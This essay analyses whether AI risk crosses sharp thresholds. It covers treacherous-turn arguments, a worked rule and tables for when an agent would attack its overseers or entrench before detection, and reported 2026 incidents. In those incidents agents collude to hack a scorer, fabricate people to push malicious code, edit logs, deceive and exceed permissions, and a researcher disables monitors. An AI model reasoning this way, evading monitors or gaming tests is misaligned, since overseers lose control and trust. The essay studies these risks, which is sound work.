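If AI is ten times as fast as people, research speeds up gradually as AI takes over the work, and handing over the last 1% adds less than a tenth to its speed. If AI is 1,000 times as fast, handing over the last 1% makes research 11 times as fast as it was just before. So replacing the last person could matter enormously, but only if AI is already far faster than people at everything else and nothing else holds research back.

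Experiments would probably limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose they take up 5% of the original time and nobody can shorten them. Even if AI works 1,000 times as fast as people, giving it the last 1% of the work done by people would raise the overall speed-up only from about 16 times to 20. AI is also likely to replace people in stages, starting with routine coding and perhaps ending with decisions about which research to pursue. I therefore think the speed of research is more likely to rise steeply before full automation than to jump suddenly at the end.

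METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* similarly argues that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all of it.

AI progress is also easier to slow down while employees still approve each stage of the work. Eth and Davidson suggest that society might slow it whenever it seems too fast and ease off when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted COVID lockdowns.

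### Two thresholds for automated research

In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) describe two thresholds that came out of a workshop of 20 experts, neither of which requires people to be entirely absent from AI research.

A laboratory passes the automation threshold when losing its AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. If laying off half of them would roughly halve the work done, the laboratory passes the threshold once agents more than double what its staff can do. Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold gain, which would mean the company had passed the threshold by April 2026, when people still directed nearly all the research. Anthropic had not passed it by then if the true gain was below twofold.

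The dangers that Clymer and colleagues associate with this threshold don't depend on faster progress. Agents with aims of their own could falsify the results of safety experiments or slip harmful material into training data. They could also set up a rogue deployment, secretly using the company's computers for their own purposes. Developers should therefore understand how their systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power.

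Checking the work of AI agents is already difficult at the current scale. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, according to Mint. Automated monitors checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people looked at about 50 of them. So little human review may be enough if the monitors work, but it leaves oversight almost entirely to them.

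The rapid-improvement threshold is closer to a critical point. AI passes it when agents could gain catastrophic abilities within about a year, using little computing power and help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Catastrophic here means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues think AI may never pass this threshold, because improvement through software alone may be slow or expensive.

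Past this threshold, a stolen model could become much more dangerous after the theft. This would weaken Ngo's argument that rogue agents would fall further and further behind the laboratories. But "little" computing power here means less than 100 times what the leading developers use for training, which no thief or rogue agent could easily get. An agent that passes the threshold inside a large company might still be unable to improve itself much on stolen servers.

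For this threshold, Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers quickly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks and secure their software against well-funded attackers and their own agents. They describe both thresholds as tools for communication rather than triggers for action. Most of the safeguards would take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that started only after reaching a threshold would be too late.

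### From faster research to catastrophe

Faster research doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself. For one thing, the acceleration has to last long enough to produce much more capable systems. If r fell below one after two quick doublings, the main result might be higher profits for an AI company that year.

The gains also have to reach the abilities that make AI dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Systems with these narrow abilities could train models very cheaply and still be poor at deceiving a suspicious official or running a secret operation for months. But they might discover a way for models to keep learning after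 training, and broad abilities could then improve quickly too.

For danger to begin, safeguards also have to fall behind, and the ones that take a fixed amount of time to build are most likely to. Safety research could speed up along with other AI research. In a sample week in July, Anthropic devoted about 12% of the computing power for its AI-driven research to safety, compared with 6% of the computing power for all its AI research.

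The danger also depends on nobody stopping the process in time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such opposition could slow progress considerably if progress still depends on more hardware, but it would do much less to slow an acceleration that runs on software alone in existing data centres.

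Finally, someone has to use the new abilities to do great harm. That could be a government or company that is suddenly far ahead of its rivals, or a criminal with a stolen model. It could also be the AI systems themselves, if their aims conflict with people's and they have a good enough chance of getting away with acting on them.

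## Is there a point at which an agent would turn on its overseers or could no longer be stopped?

An AI system whose aims conflict with people's may still have reason to behave well, because people can retrain it or shut it down. It would lose that reason once it could get away with pursuing its own aims, so its behaviour could change abruptly even if its ability had risen smoothly. Bostrom calls this a *treacherous turn* in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

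In Bostrom's story, self-driving vehicles and military robots cause fewer accidents as they become smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers later test a much more general system in a sealed environment. Its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent, so they let it out, and it turns on them. The tests had accurately recorded how the system behaved while it was too weak to win. Bostrom writes that there is a "pivot point" beyond which more intelligence makes such a system more dangerous instead of safer.

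A system could turn on its overseers without having planned to from the start. In one of Bostrom's examples, the system's goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, and at first the only way to do that is to work well. Later, with the same goal, it becomes clever enough to think of implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of his brain. Bostrom also imagines a system that doesn't mind being shut down, because its successor will have similar goals. It might deliberately malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers, so that they put more trust in the successor.

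### The odds at which an attack pays

Suppose an agent values a successful takeover at W, continued cooperation at C and a failed attempt at F. If its chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pW + (1 − p)F on average. The agent does better by attacking when this is more than C, which means

p > (C − F)/(W − F)

If a successful attack is worth 100 to the agent (W), cooperation 60 (C) and a failed attack 0 (F), the agent attacks once its chance of success exceeds 60%. Below that it cooperates, so someone who watched only its behaviour couldn't tell whether its chance was 5% or 59%.

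| Situation | W | C | F | The agent attacks above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 100 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Cooperation pays better | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| The agent expects its developer to replace it soon | 100 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| Failure costs the agent little | 100 | 60 | 50 | 20% |
| Failure is much worse than nothing | 100 | 60 | −100 | 80% |

The threshold therefore depends on the agent's situation as well as its ability. An agent with a 30% chance of success would cooperate in the starting example but attack if it learned that its developer was about to replace it.

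C also includes the chance to attack later. Suppose an attack has a 70% chance of succeeding today, and the agent expects a 95% chance next year. Attacking now is worth 70 and waiting is worth 95, so the agent waits, even though 70% is above the original threshold. But if there is a 30% chance that its developer replaces it first and leaves it with nothing, waiting is worth only 66.5, and it attacks now. Fast progress in AI could therefore make an agent more willing to wait if it expects to become stronger itself, or less willing if it expects a stronger successor with different aims.

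### What the rule assumes about the agent

The agent must want something that a takeover would help it get. An agent that only wants to finish today's spreadsheet gains almost nothing from taking over the world, so its W is hardly larger than its C and the threshold is close to 100%. The rule also doesn't cover agents that would refuse to attack whatever the odds, which developers hope to build.

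The agent needs foresight too. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, discuss a model that pretends to share its developers' aims so that they won't modify it. Such a model must expect the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training stops or because the model itself finds a way to remove the threat. The model might pretend even if this expectation is wrong. Hubinger and colleagues think a model could hardly discover by trial and error that the threat can end, so it would have to reason this out or already suspect it.

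A small experiment fits this view. The evaluation team of TrojAI, a US research programme on hidden behaviour in AI, trained agents by trial and error in simple environments with an observer, and set the rewards to favour a treacherous turn. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), no agent developed one on its own, but the team could easily produce one by tampering with the training data or having an agent imitate examples. This is weak evidence about language models, which can reason in words and were probably trained on text about treacherous turns.

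### Methods that have to work the first time

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page in the online supplement to their book. Developers have to give an AI acceptable aims before it can kill them or resist correction, and the AI must keep those aims afterwards. But developers can safely test their methods only on AIs that can't yet do either.

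In their example, you are thinking of making a co-worker called Bob dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town, but the townspeople would be watching and could throw him out, so you would learn little from his good behaviour there about what he'd do with an army.

One possible solution is to trick a weaker AI into believing it could take over, and train it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this only tests an AI that is easy to fool. Being told you have a weapon is also different from building one yourself and knowing it works. Another proposal is to have several superintelligent AIs police each other, but that arrangement would also have to work the first time. Researchers could also try to read an AI's thoughts and predict what it would do with real power, but they'd be relying on an untested theory of how minds change as they become more intelligent.

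Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with Newton's physics, which passed nearly every test people could run for two centuries but fails near the speed of light. The early signs that it was wrong were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) agrees that there may be a first time when an AI could disempower humanity if it tried. From then on, safety depends on the AI choosing not to, because people can no longer rely on it being unable to. But he points out that a first critical attempt isn't necessarily risky. You couldn't learn from your mistake if a new bottle of water were poisoned, for example, yet the first sip is usually safe. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising under similar but less dangerous conditions.

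So the disagreement is mainly about how much the earlier tests can teach. An AI agent might behave well in a test only because it recognizes that it is being tested, a problem that engineers preparing for a moon landing don't have with their rocket.

### Would early attempts give warning?

*A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, objects to a sharp division between before and after that point. Barak expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last and with more responsibility in the real world. An early model would be an intern, a later one a manager, and a still later one the mayor of a town. For the failure to come as a surprise, every model would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds very unlikely. He thinks that if things go badly, people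 will have had many chances to prevent it and missed them all. He also expects defenders to have better AI at each stage.

One commenter replied that however gradually AI progresses, failure at some point goes from something people can learn from to something that kills them, and methods developed before that point have to work after it.

Barak's case is stronger if many systems have different goals and different estimates of their chances of success, because some would attack much too early. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 agents would each attack if they estimated their chance of success at above 60%, but their estimates contain random errors. The table shows how many would attack, depending on the typical size (standard deviation) of the errors.

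| True chance of success | Typical error of 5 points | Typical error of 10 points | Typical error of 20 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| 30% | 0 | 1 | 67 |
| 40% | 0 | 23 | 159 |
| 50% | 23 | 159 | 309 |
| 60% | 500 | 500 | 500 |

If agents make large errors in estimating their chance of success, a few overconfident ones attack when they have almost no chance, and people get a fairly harmless warning. If the errors are typically 5 percentage points, no agent attacks until its true chance is about 45%, so the first attack has nearly even odds of causing a catastrophe. Better agents will probably make smaller errors. Copies of the same model may also make the same error, in which case a thousand copies provide little more variety than one.

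Differences in goals help in a similar way, because an agent with little to gain from cooperating will attack at lower odds of success. Another commenter on Barak's essay accepted that an AI might attack with a 10% chance of winning because it expects stronger AIs to replace it. Such an attempt could serve as a warning, but people would still have no experience of an AI that is 95% sure of winning.

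Another comment describes a harder case for Barak's view, the hardest one, in which agents can reliably hide their intentions at a level of ability far below the one needed for a takeover. Researchers could then study only agents that are bad at hiding, but their methods would have to work on agents that are good at it and may differ in other ways too. Barak doubts that a model would care only about taking over the world yet be content to let a model several generations later do it. He expects the tendency to act covertly to change gradually from one model to the next, which would give people time to notice it.

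Attempts may also cluster. Carlsmith notes that one agent's visible attempt could give other agents a reason to join in, by weakening society or exposing them to closer scrutiny. A war or natural disaster could change the odds for many agents at once.

### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, with help from Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack.

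Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automatic scorer worked, although press reports at the time said they wanted the answers to the test. Many had tasks that faults in the benchmark made impossible, and were looking for a way to pass anyway. They also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

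The agents' behaviour fits the defection rule if W is a passing score. An agent with an impossible task gets almost nothing by following the rules. If failing by cheating is no worse than failing honestly, C and F are nearly equal, and even a tiny chance of success is enough to favour cheating. You'd expect agents in that position to make clumsy early attempts. One way to prevent these would be to give agents credit for reporting that a task can't be done.

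They didn't all act at the same time. Graber (2026), in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety*, models each agent's choice as a threshold in belief, meaning how confident it is that the scorer checks where answers come from. It attacks only if that confidence exceeds

η/(η + m)

Here η is the danger the agent sees in attacking, and m combines how far it and the group could alter the records that a scorer might check. If η is 1 and m is 3, only agents that are more than 25% confident attack. If somebody then announces a discovery that raises m to 9, the threshold drops to 10%, and everyone between 10% and 25% joins too. (The numbers are invented.)

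A steady minority of agents attacked for about 30 hours before most of the others joined within a day. Graber attributes this to differing beliefs and a series of public discoveries, rather than to agents copying each other. Different estimates spread out the attempts, as Barak's side would expect, but shared news then led most of the group to join at once, even though the underlying models didn't become more capable that day. However, Graber built his model to fit one incident, and it doesn't explain the discoveries, which came from about a dozen agents. The investigators' report mentions an agent that refused to take part because it thought the plan was malicious.

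Other incidents came to light that summer. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that Anthropic's models gained access to three organisations' systems after an outside evaluator mistakenly gave the models internet access during tests. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had given models internet access on purpose, one agent invented several people to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone noticed, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In all these cases, people took at least several days, and sometimes weeks or months, to detect the behaviour.

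Most of the evidence about agents' motives suggests that they were trying too hard to finish their tasks. OpenAI found that in about one in 400 internal coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models, did something users would strongly object to. The company blamed overeagerness and a habit of reading instructions too permissively, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR had documented 44 incidents at major AI companies by May and wants outside researchers to study what caused the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

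This record is evidence against the idea that agents will look harmless until they're strong enough to win. These agents broke rules while they were still fairly easy to catch, and people learned from it. But they were only trying to get a passing score. An agent with long-term aims that was waiting for better odds wouldn't have caused an incident, so the record can't rule out that such an agent exists. One of Barak's critics wanted to see safety failures fall to nearly zero in current models before trusting the same methods with stronger ones, and the methods failed to meet that standard in 2026.

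### How robust a rogue deployment could be

A few months earlier, METR had looked for both motive and ability. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it studied whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment without people's knowledge or permission, and how hard such a deployment would be to stop. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

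According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete some software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

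The most advanced models also needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so monitors that read their reasoning had a good chance of detecting a plot. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. But if the monitors had also read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. This makes it less plausible that models of that time could have secretly waited a long time for a chance to take power, though the same reassurance wouldn't apply to later models if they could plan without writing anything down.

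METR's conclusions differ according to how hard people try to stop the agents.

| What the company does | What agents could do in February and March 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Its usual monitoring | Plausibly start a small rogue deployment |
| An active investigation | Not hide a deployment of significant scale |
| A high-priority effort to shut it down | Not keep the deployment running |

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months if companies did not improve their alignment, security and monitoring, according to a passage quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026).

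METR described limits to the assessment. Companies could leave without anyone announcing it, and could remove non-public information. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its working relationships.

The July incident falls between METR's categories. OpenAI had started the agents, but it hadn't approved their joint project. The group was large, but it depended on OpenAI's computers, and the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators didn't know why so many had ended at once, so the incident is weak evidence of how well a company can stop agents that resist.

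METR tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026 but had apparently not published one by early November. It had published narrower reviews of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

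### Unstoppable by whom?

Whether people can stop an agent depends on their defences as well as on the agent. For example, a company that reads an agent's logs every hour might prevent any harm from an agent that it couldn't stop if it read them only once a month.

Suppose an agent needs ten days of unnoticed work to become too entrenched to remove, and the company has a fixed chance of catching it each day. A more capable agent needs only five days. The table shows each agent's chance of becoming entrenched before the company catches it.

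| Chance of detection per day | Agent that needs ten days | Agent that needs five days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 11% | 33% |
| 10% | 35% | 59% |
| 7% | 48% | 70% |
| 4% | 66% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 95% |

Suppose both agents attack when their chance of success exceeds 60%. The slower one cooperates at a detection rate of 7% but attacks if the company becomes less careful and the rate falls to 4%, even though the agent is no more capable than before. The faster agent already attacks at 7%, and raising the rate to 10% would just barely deter it. So an agent's betrayal can be abrupt, but no fixed level of planning ability triggers it.

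An agent's robustness against being stopped is a matter of degree, as METR's findings show, but it can increase quickly if success at one stage weakens the defences at the next. If an agent disabled some monitors and cut its daily risk of detection from 10% to 1%, its chance of going undetected for another ten days would rise from 35% to 90%. Getting a working copy outside the company's systems could also make the agent harder to stop, since the company couldn't simply switch that copy off.

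Whether an AI agent can be stopped depends on society's power as well as its own, so Carlsmith wants society to stay powerful enough that no single agent could take over even if it tried. No human being today could take over the world without other people's help, however clever or ruthless. But keeping a very capable agent in check may require other capable agents to guard networks or review its work, and people would then depend on those agents not joining it. Carlsmith thinks preventing the agents from communicating secretly could help for a while, but probably not once their dealings become too complex for people to follow.

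Whether an agent is stopped in time also depends on how disruptive stopping it would be. If a company can remove an agent only by switching off all its servers for a week, managers who aren't sure that anything is wrong may put off the shutdown until it would no longer work.

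## What would count as evidence that a threshold is real?

The continuity view and the threshold view differ on whether some small gain in planning ability will add far more risk than the gains before it. Steadily improving agents and no catastrophe so far are consistent with both views, because the evidence below a threshold can look the same whichever is true.

Supporters of either view can also easily protect it from being proved wrong. A threshold that hasn't appeared could always lie a little higher, and almost any steep rise looks smooth if you look closely enough. Supporters of the threshold view therefore have to say what changes at the threshold and how to measure it. Supporters of the continuity view have to say how steep a rise their view allows, for instance by predicting that no single new model will add more than one percentage point to the yearly risk of catastrophe.

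### Does a jump survive a different way of scoring?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) described abilities that small language models lack and that appear suddenly in larger ones. On some tasks, models did no better than random guessing up to a certain size, and then did much better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and specialised coding as examples. If dangerous abilities appeared this way, a developer could train a slightly larger model and get a dangerous ability that earlier models had shown no sign of.

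Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose models of increasing size do multiplications with ten-digit answers. On average, each model gets one more digit right than the one before it, and mistakes in different digits are independent.

| Model | Chance of getting each digit right | Digits right, on average | Answers entirely right, out of 100 |
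| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 5 | 0.1 |
| B | 60% | 6 | 0.6 |
| C | 70% | 7 | 2.8 |
| D | 80% | 8 | 11 |
| E | 90% | 9 | 35 |
| F | 100% | 10 | 100 |

The first three models fail almost completely and the next three improve rapidly if only fully correct answers count, but progress is perfectly steady if each digit is scored. Schaeffer and colleagues replotted published results with continuous scores of this kind and found mostly smooth improvement. They accepted that some real jumps might exist, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes.

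But sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. Someone who has nine of the ten digits of a password can't log in. In such tasks, the jump in consequences is real, and the continuous score is useful because it lets us predict the jump. Anyone who knew that models A, B and C got 50%, 60% and 70% of digits right could have forecast the scores of D and E before those models existed.

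Some jumps also remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two multiple-choice exams at successive stages of training. It measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the right answer, and the Brier score, which squares the gap between the model's probabilities and the truth. All three improved markedly only after the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, fell below a certain level.

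*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that differed only in the random numbers used to train them. When the models had to add longer numbers than those in their training data, their results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous score. The chance that a model has an ability could therefore rise smoothly with size while each model either has it or doesn't. A developer that can afford only one very large training run wouldn't know in advance whether its model would have the ability.

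These studies test small models or use exam questions, so their results are far removed from covert planning. They show that capability jumps can be real, so the metric objection doesn't apply to all of them. They don't show a critical point in danger, because no process in these experiments reinforces itself.

### How Fermi's team predicted a critical point

A critical point in a chain reaction is easier to test for, because people can locate it before they reach it. In autumn 1942, Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, by stacking graphite bricks in layers. Many of the bricks held lumps of uranium. The team needed to know in advance which layer would let a chain reaction sustain itself.

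Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, describes the method. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. This activity, A, increases with the number of neutrons and heads for infinity as the pile approaches its critical size, so it's hard to extrapolate. The team therefore plotted

R²/A

where R is the effective radius of the pile. (The R² allows for the increase in A that would come from a larger pile even if the material only just sustained a reaction at infinite size.) This figure falls to zero at the critical point, so the team could extend the line and read off the layer where it would get there.

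*Chicago Pile 1*, an encyclopaedia article, gives the falling figure as 390 at layer 15, 320 at layer 19, 270 at layer 25 and 149 at layer 36. A straight line through these points reaches zero at about layer 49, but the pile went critical at about layer 57. The later layers probably contributed less because they were smaller and the best materials were near the centre. An early prediction could therefore be off by several layers, and the team kept measuring as they built.

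Before construction, they had also tried to predict the result by testing the three main arrangements of uranium and graphite separately and estimating how strongly each would multiply neutrons. The estimates were too low. The pile became critical at three-quarters of the height predicted by the most cautious estimates, so anyone relying on the separate tests would have expected much more time. They discovered the error by taking measurements on the pile itself.

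On 2 December the team pulled out the last control rod a little at a time. According to Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*, the neutron count rose and then levelled off after each pull, and Fermi correctly predicted the level it would reach.

### The same method for agents that copy themselves

The inverse works because of the earlier formula for chains that die out, T = 1/(1 − r), which can also be written as

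1/T = 1 − r

For rogue agents, T is the average number of copies that descend from one agent, including itself. Suppose researchers put four successive models in a sealed network with simulated customers, realistic prices for computing power, and defenders who remove any copies they find. The average totals are low, at 1.25, 1.43, 1.67 and 2.0, but their inverses fall steadily, from 0.8 to 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If the inverse keeps falling by 0.1 per model, it will reach zero five models after the fourth, which means T will have grown without limit.

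This would be much stronger evidence for a threshold than another demonstration that a model can copy its own files. If the inverse instead levelled off at 0.4 while models kept improving, that would be evidence against a threshold, at least with those defences.

The measurement would be noisy because most chains end quickly and a few become very long. At an r of 0.8, the true average chain length is 5. If the number of copies each agent makes follows a Poisson distribution (the usual one for random events), the average for 100 chains would typically fall between about 3 and 7, which corresponds to an r between 0.67 and 0.86. Researchers would need several hundred chains for each model to see a clear trend.

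AI developers also can't add ability one layer at a time. A new model might raise r from 0.7 to 1.1 in a single step, and researchers would have no measurements in between. They could make the steps smaller by testing models partway through training, or by starting with very strong defences and gradually relaxing them.

Another difference is that neutrons behave the same way in every pile. A test in a sealed network measures r only for that network, and real defenders may be slower or real customers harder to fool. The UK AI Security Institute's tests have a further weakness because they measure replication skills separately, much like the separate tests of materials that misled Fermi's team.

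The method should also work for AI research, where the r of 0.6 estimated from Anthropic's staff survey would leave an inverse of 0.4. It doesn't work for an agent waiting for a good chance to attack, because such an agent starts no chains that anyone could count.

### Slow recovery as a warning sign

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes a different kind of warning: many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. A lake slowly filling with fertiliser may at first clear within days after a storm stirs up the mud, then take weeks, and eventually stay murky permanently.

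Suppose a random disturbance of typical size 1 hits a system every week, and a fixed share of each disturbance remains a week later.

| Share left after a week | Weeks until 90% of a disturbance is gone | Typical size of the swings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 22 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 229 | 7.1 |

The swings grow because each disturbance arrives before the system has recovered from earlier ones. Someone could therefore notice that a tipping point is approaching without knowing what causes it.

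Chains that die out also change more slowly as r approaches 1. If r is 0.5, an outbreak of 1,000 rogue copies shrinks to 100 in about three generations. At 0.9 it takes 22 generations, and at 0.99 it takes 229. Smyth reports that the neutron count in Fermi's pile likewise took a long time to level off when the pile was just below critical.

Security teams could track how long it takes to clear each outbreak of self-copying software, and governments could track how quickly hospitals or power companies recover from comparable cyberattacks. The second measure is relevant to Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which accumulated damage gradually weakens a society's ability to repair itself.

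Slow recovery gives no warning if a single large shock pushes a system past its tipping point while it still recovers quickly from small ones. It also gives no warning if conditions change faster than the system can respond. If hospitals take six months to recover from an attack and attackers' tools improve greatly every four months, nobody can observe a series of recoveries under similar conditions. An agent that decides to attack once its odds are good enough also doesn't pass through a period of slow recovery first.

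False alarms can also happen. A hospital may recover more slowly because it has cut its IT staff, and swings may grow because the attacks have become bigger. You'd want to compare recoveries from attacks of about the same size, but there may be too few of those.

### Has METR's time horizon jumped?

The growth of METR's time horizons does not look like the approach to a critical point in ability. METR compared how well several curves fit the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025, and reports that an exponential did much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date).

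Time horizons have probably grown faster since 2024. METR (2026) re-estimated them with 228 tasks instead of 170 and found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. With the older set of tasks, the figure since 2024 had been 109 days. The acceleration appears with both sets, which is some evidence that it's real, although the sets share most of their tasks. Its size depends on which tasks METR includes.

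Individual jumps are even harder to judge. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Starting from five hours, the slower trend would have given about 6.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and the faster one about nine, so 12 looks like a jump. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote in early March that her January forecast, a longest horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, already seemed much too conservative.

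But when METR (2026) left out the tasks that anyone can read online, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, which lies between the two trends. Nearly all the difference came from a few tasks about optimising machine-learning code. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, and METR thought the scores were probably legitimate.

The horizon also depends on the curve METR fits. In one check, METR pretended that Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the curve could be steeper. An apparent jump that shrinks or disappears after reasonable changes like these is weak evidence for a threshold.

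The most capable models are the hardest to measure. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Cotra gives Opus 4.6 a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A real jump from 12 to 30 hours could easily go undetected in such data. METR added longer tasks in November to help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

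### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch's Capabilities Index seems to confirm the acceleration. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. An acceleration in two separate measures at about the same time would be better evidence than an acceleration in one.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that the measures aren't as separate as they look. Researchers design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models. If they started writing benchmarks in which the same real improvement produced a larger gain in score, progress would seem to speed up on any measure that depends on those benchmarks.

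He also argues that neither scale has meaningful units. Nobody knows whether a rise from 130 to 140 on Epoch's index is as large as one from 140 to 150, because the distances depend on Epoch's assumption that a model's ability has a particular S-shaped relation to its score on every benchmark. Time horizons have the same problem. If every hour counted equally, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined.

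A bend in such a curve is therefore not enough to show a threshold, because stretching the vertical scale can straighten it. The order of the models is more reliable, and researchers can test predictions that don't depend on the scale. For example, someone who expects a threshold could name ten tasks that every current model always fails and predict that the next model will usually complete all ten.

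### A benchmark that went from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months

The clearest recent candidate for a jump is in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. Players get no instructions and must work out the goal and the rules by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark in March, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

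The scoring exaggerates the gain. If a person needs h moves to finish a level and the AI needs a moves, the AI scores (h/a)², with a cap for unusually fast solutions. An agent gets 25% if it needs twice as many moves as a person, and 4% if it needs five times as many. The foundation stops the run at about that point, so a slower agent gets nothing.

The jump is not just a product of the scoring, because the share of levels finished also rose at least fivefold in six months. ARC Prize's rules put limits on this share, if later levels are given more weight, as they are in the benchmark. A finished level scores at least about 4%, so the best model in March, with a total of 0.5%, finished at most an eighth of the levels. A game's score can't exceed the share of its levels that the model finished, so Astra finished at least 62.7%.

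GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had already scored 7.8%, so the rise wasn't a single leap from zero. ARC Prize observed that models tend either to misunderstand a game or, once they grasp its rules, to play it about as efficiently as people. Progress on one game can therefore be abrupt while the average over many games rises more gradually.

The score also depends heavily on the harness, the program that passes information between the game and the model. On the same day that Astra scored 62.7%, it scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its private reasoning between moves and summarised long histories. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared this 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported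 that the same two features raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing models. The higher figure is more relevant for judging danger, because anyone misusing a model, or a rogue agent setting up its own copies, can choose the harness that works best. A safety test run in September with the standard harness would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

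### A bend in capability is not yet a bend in danger

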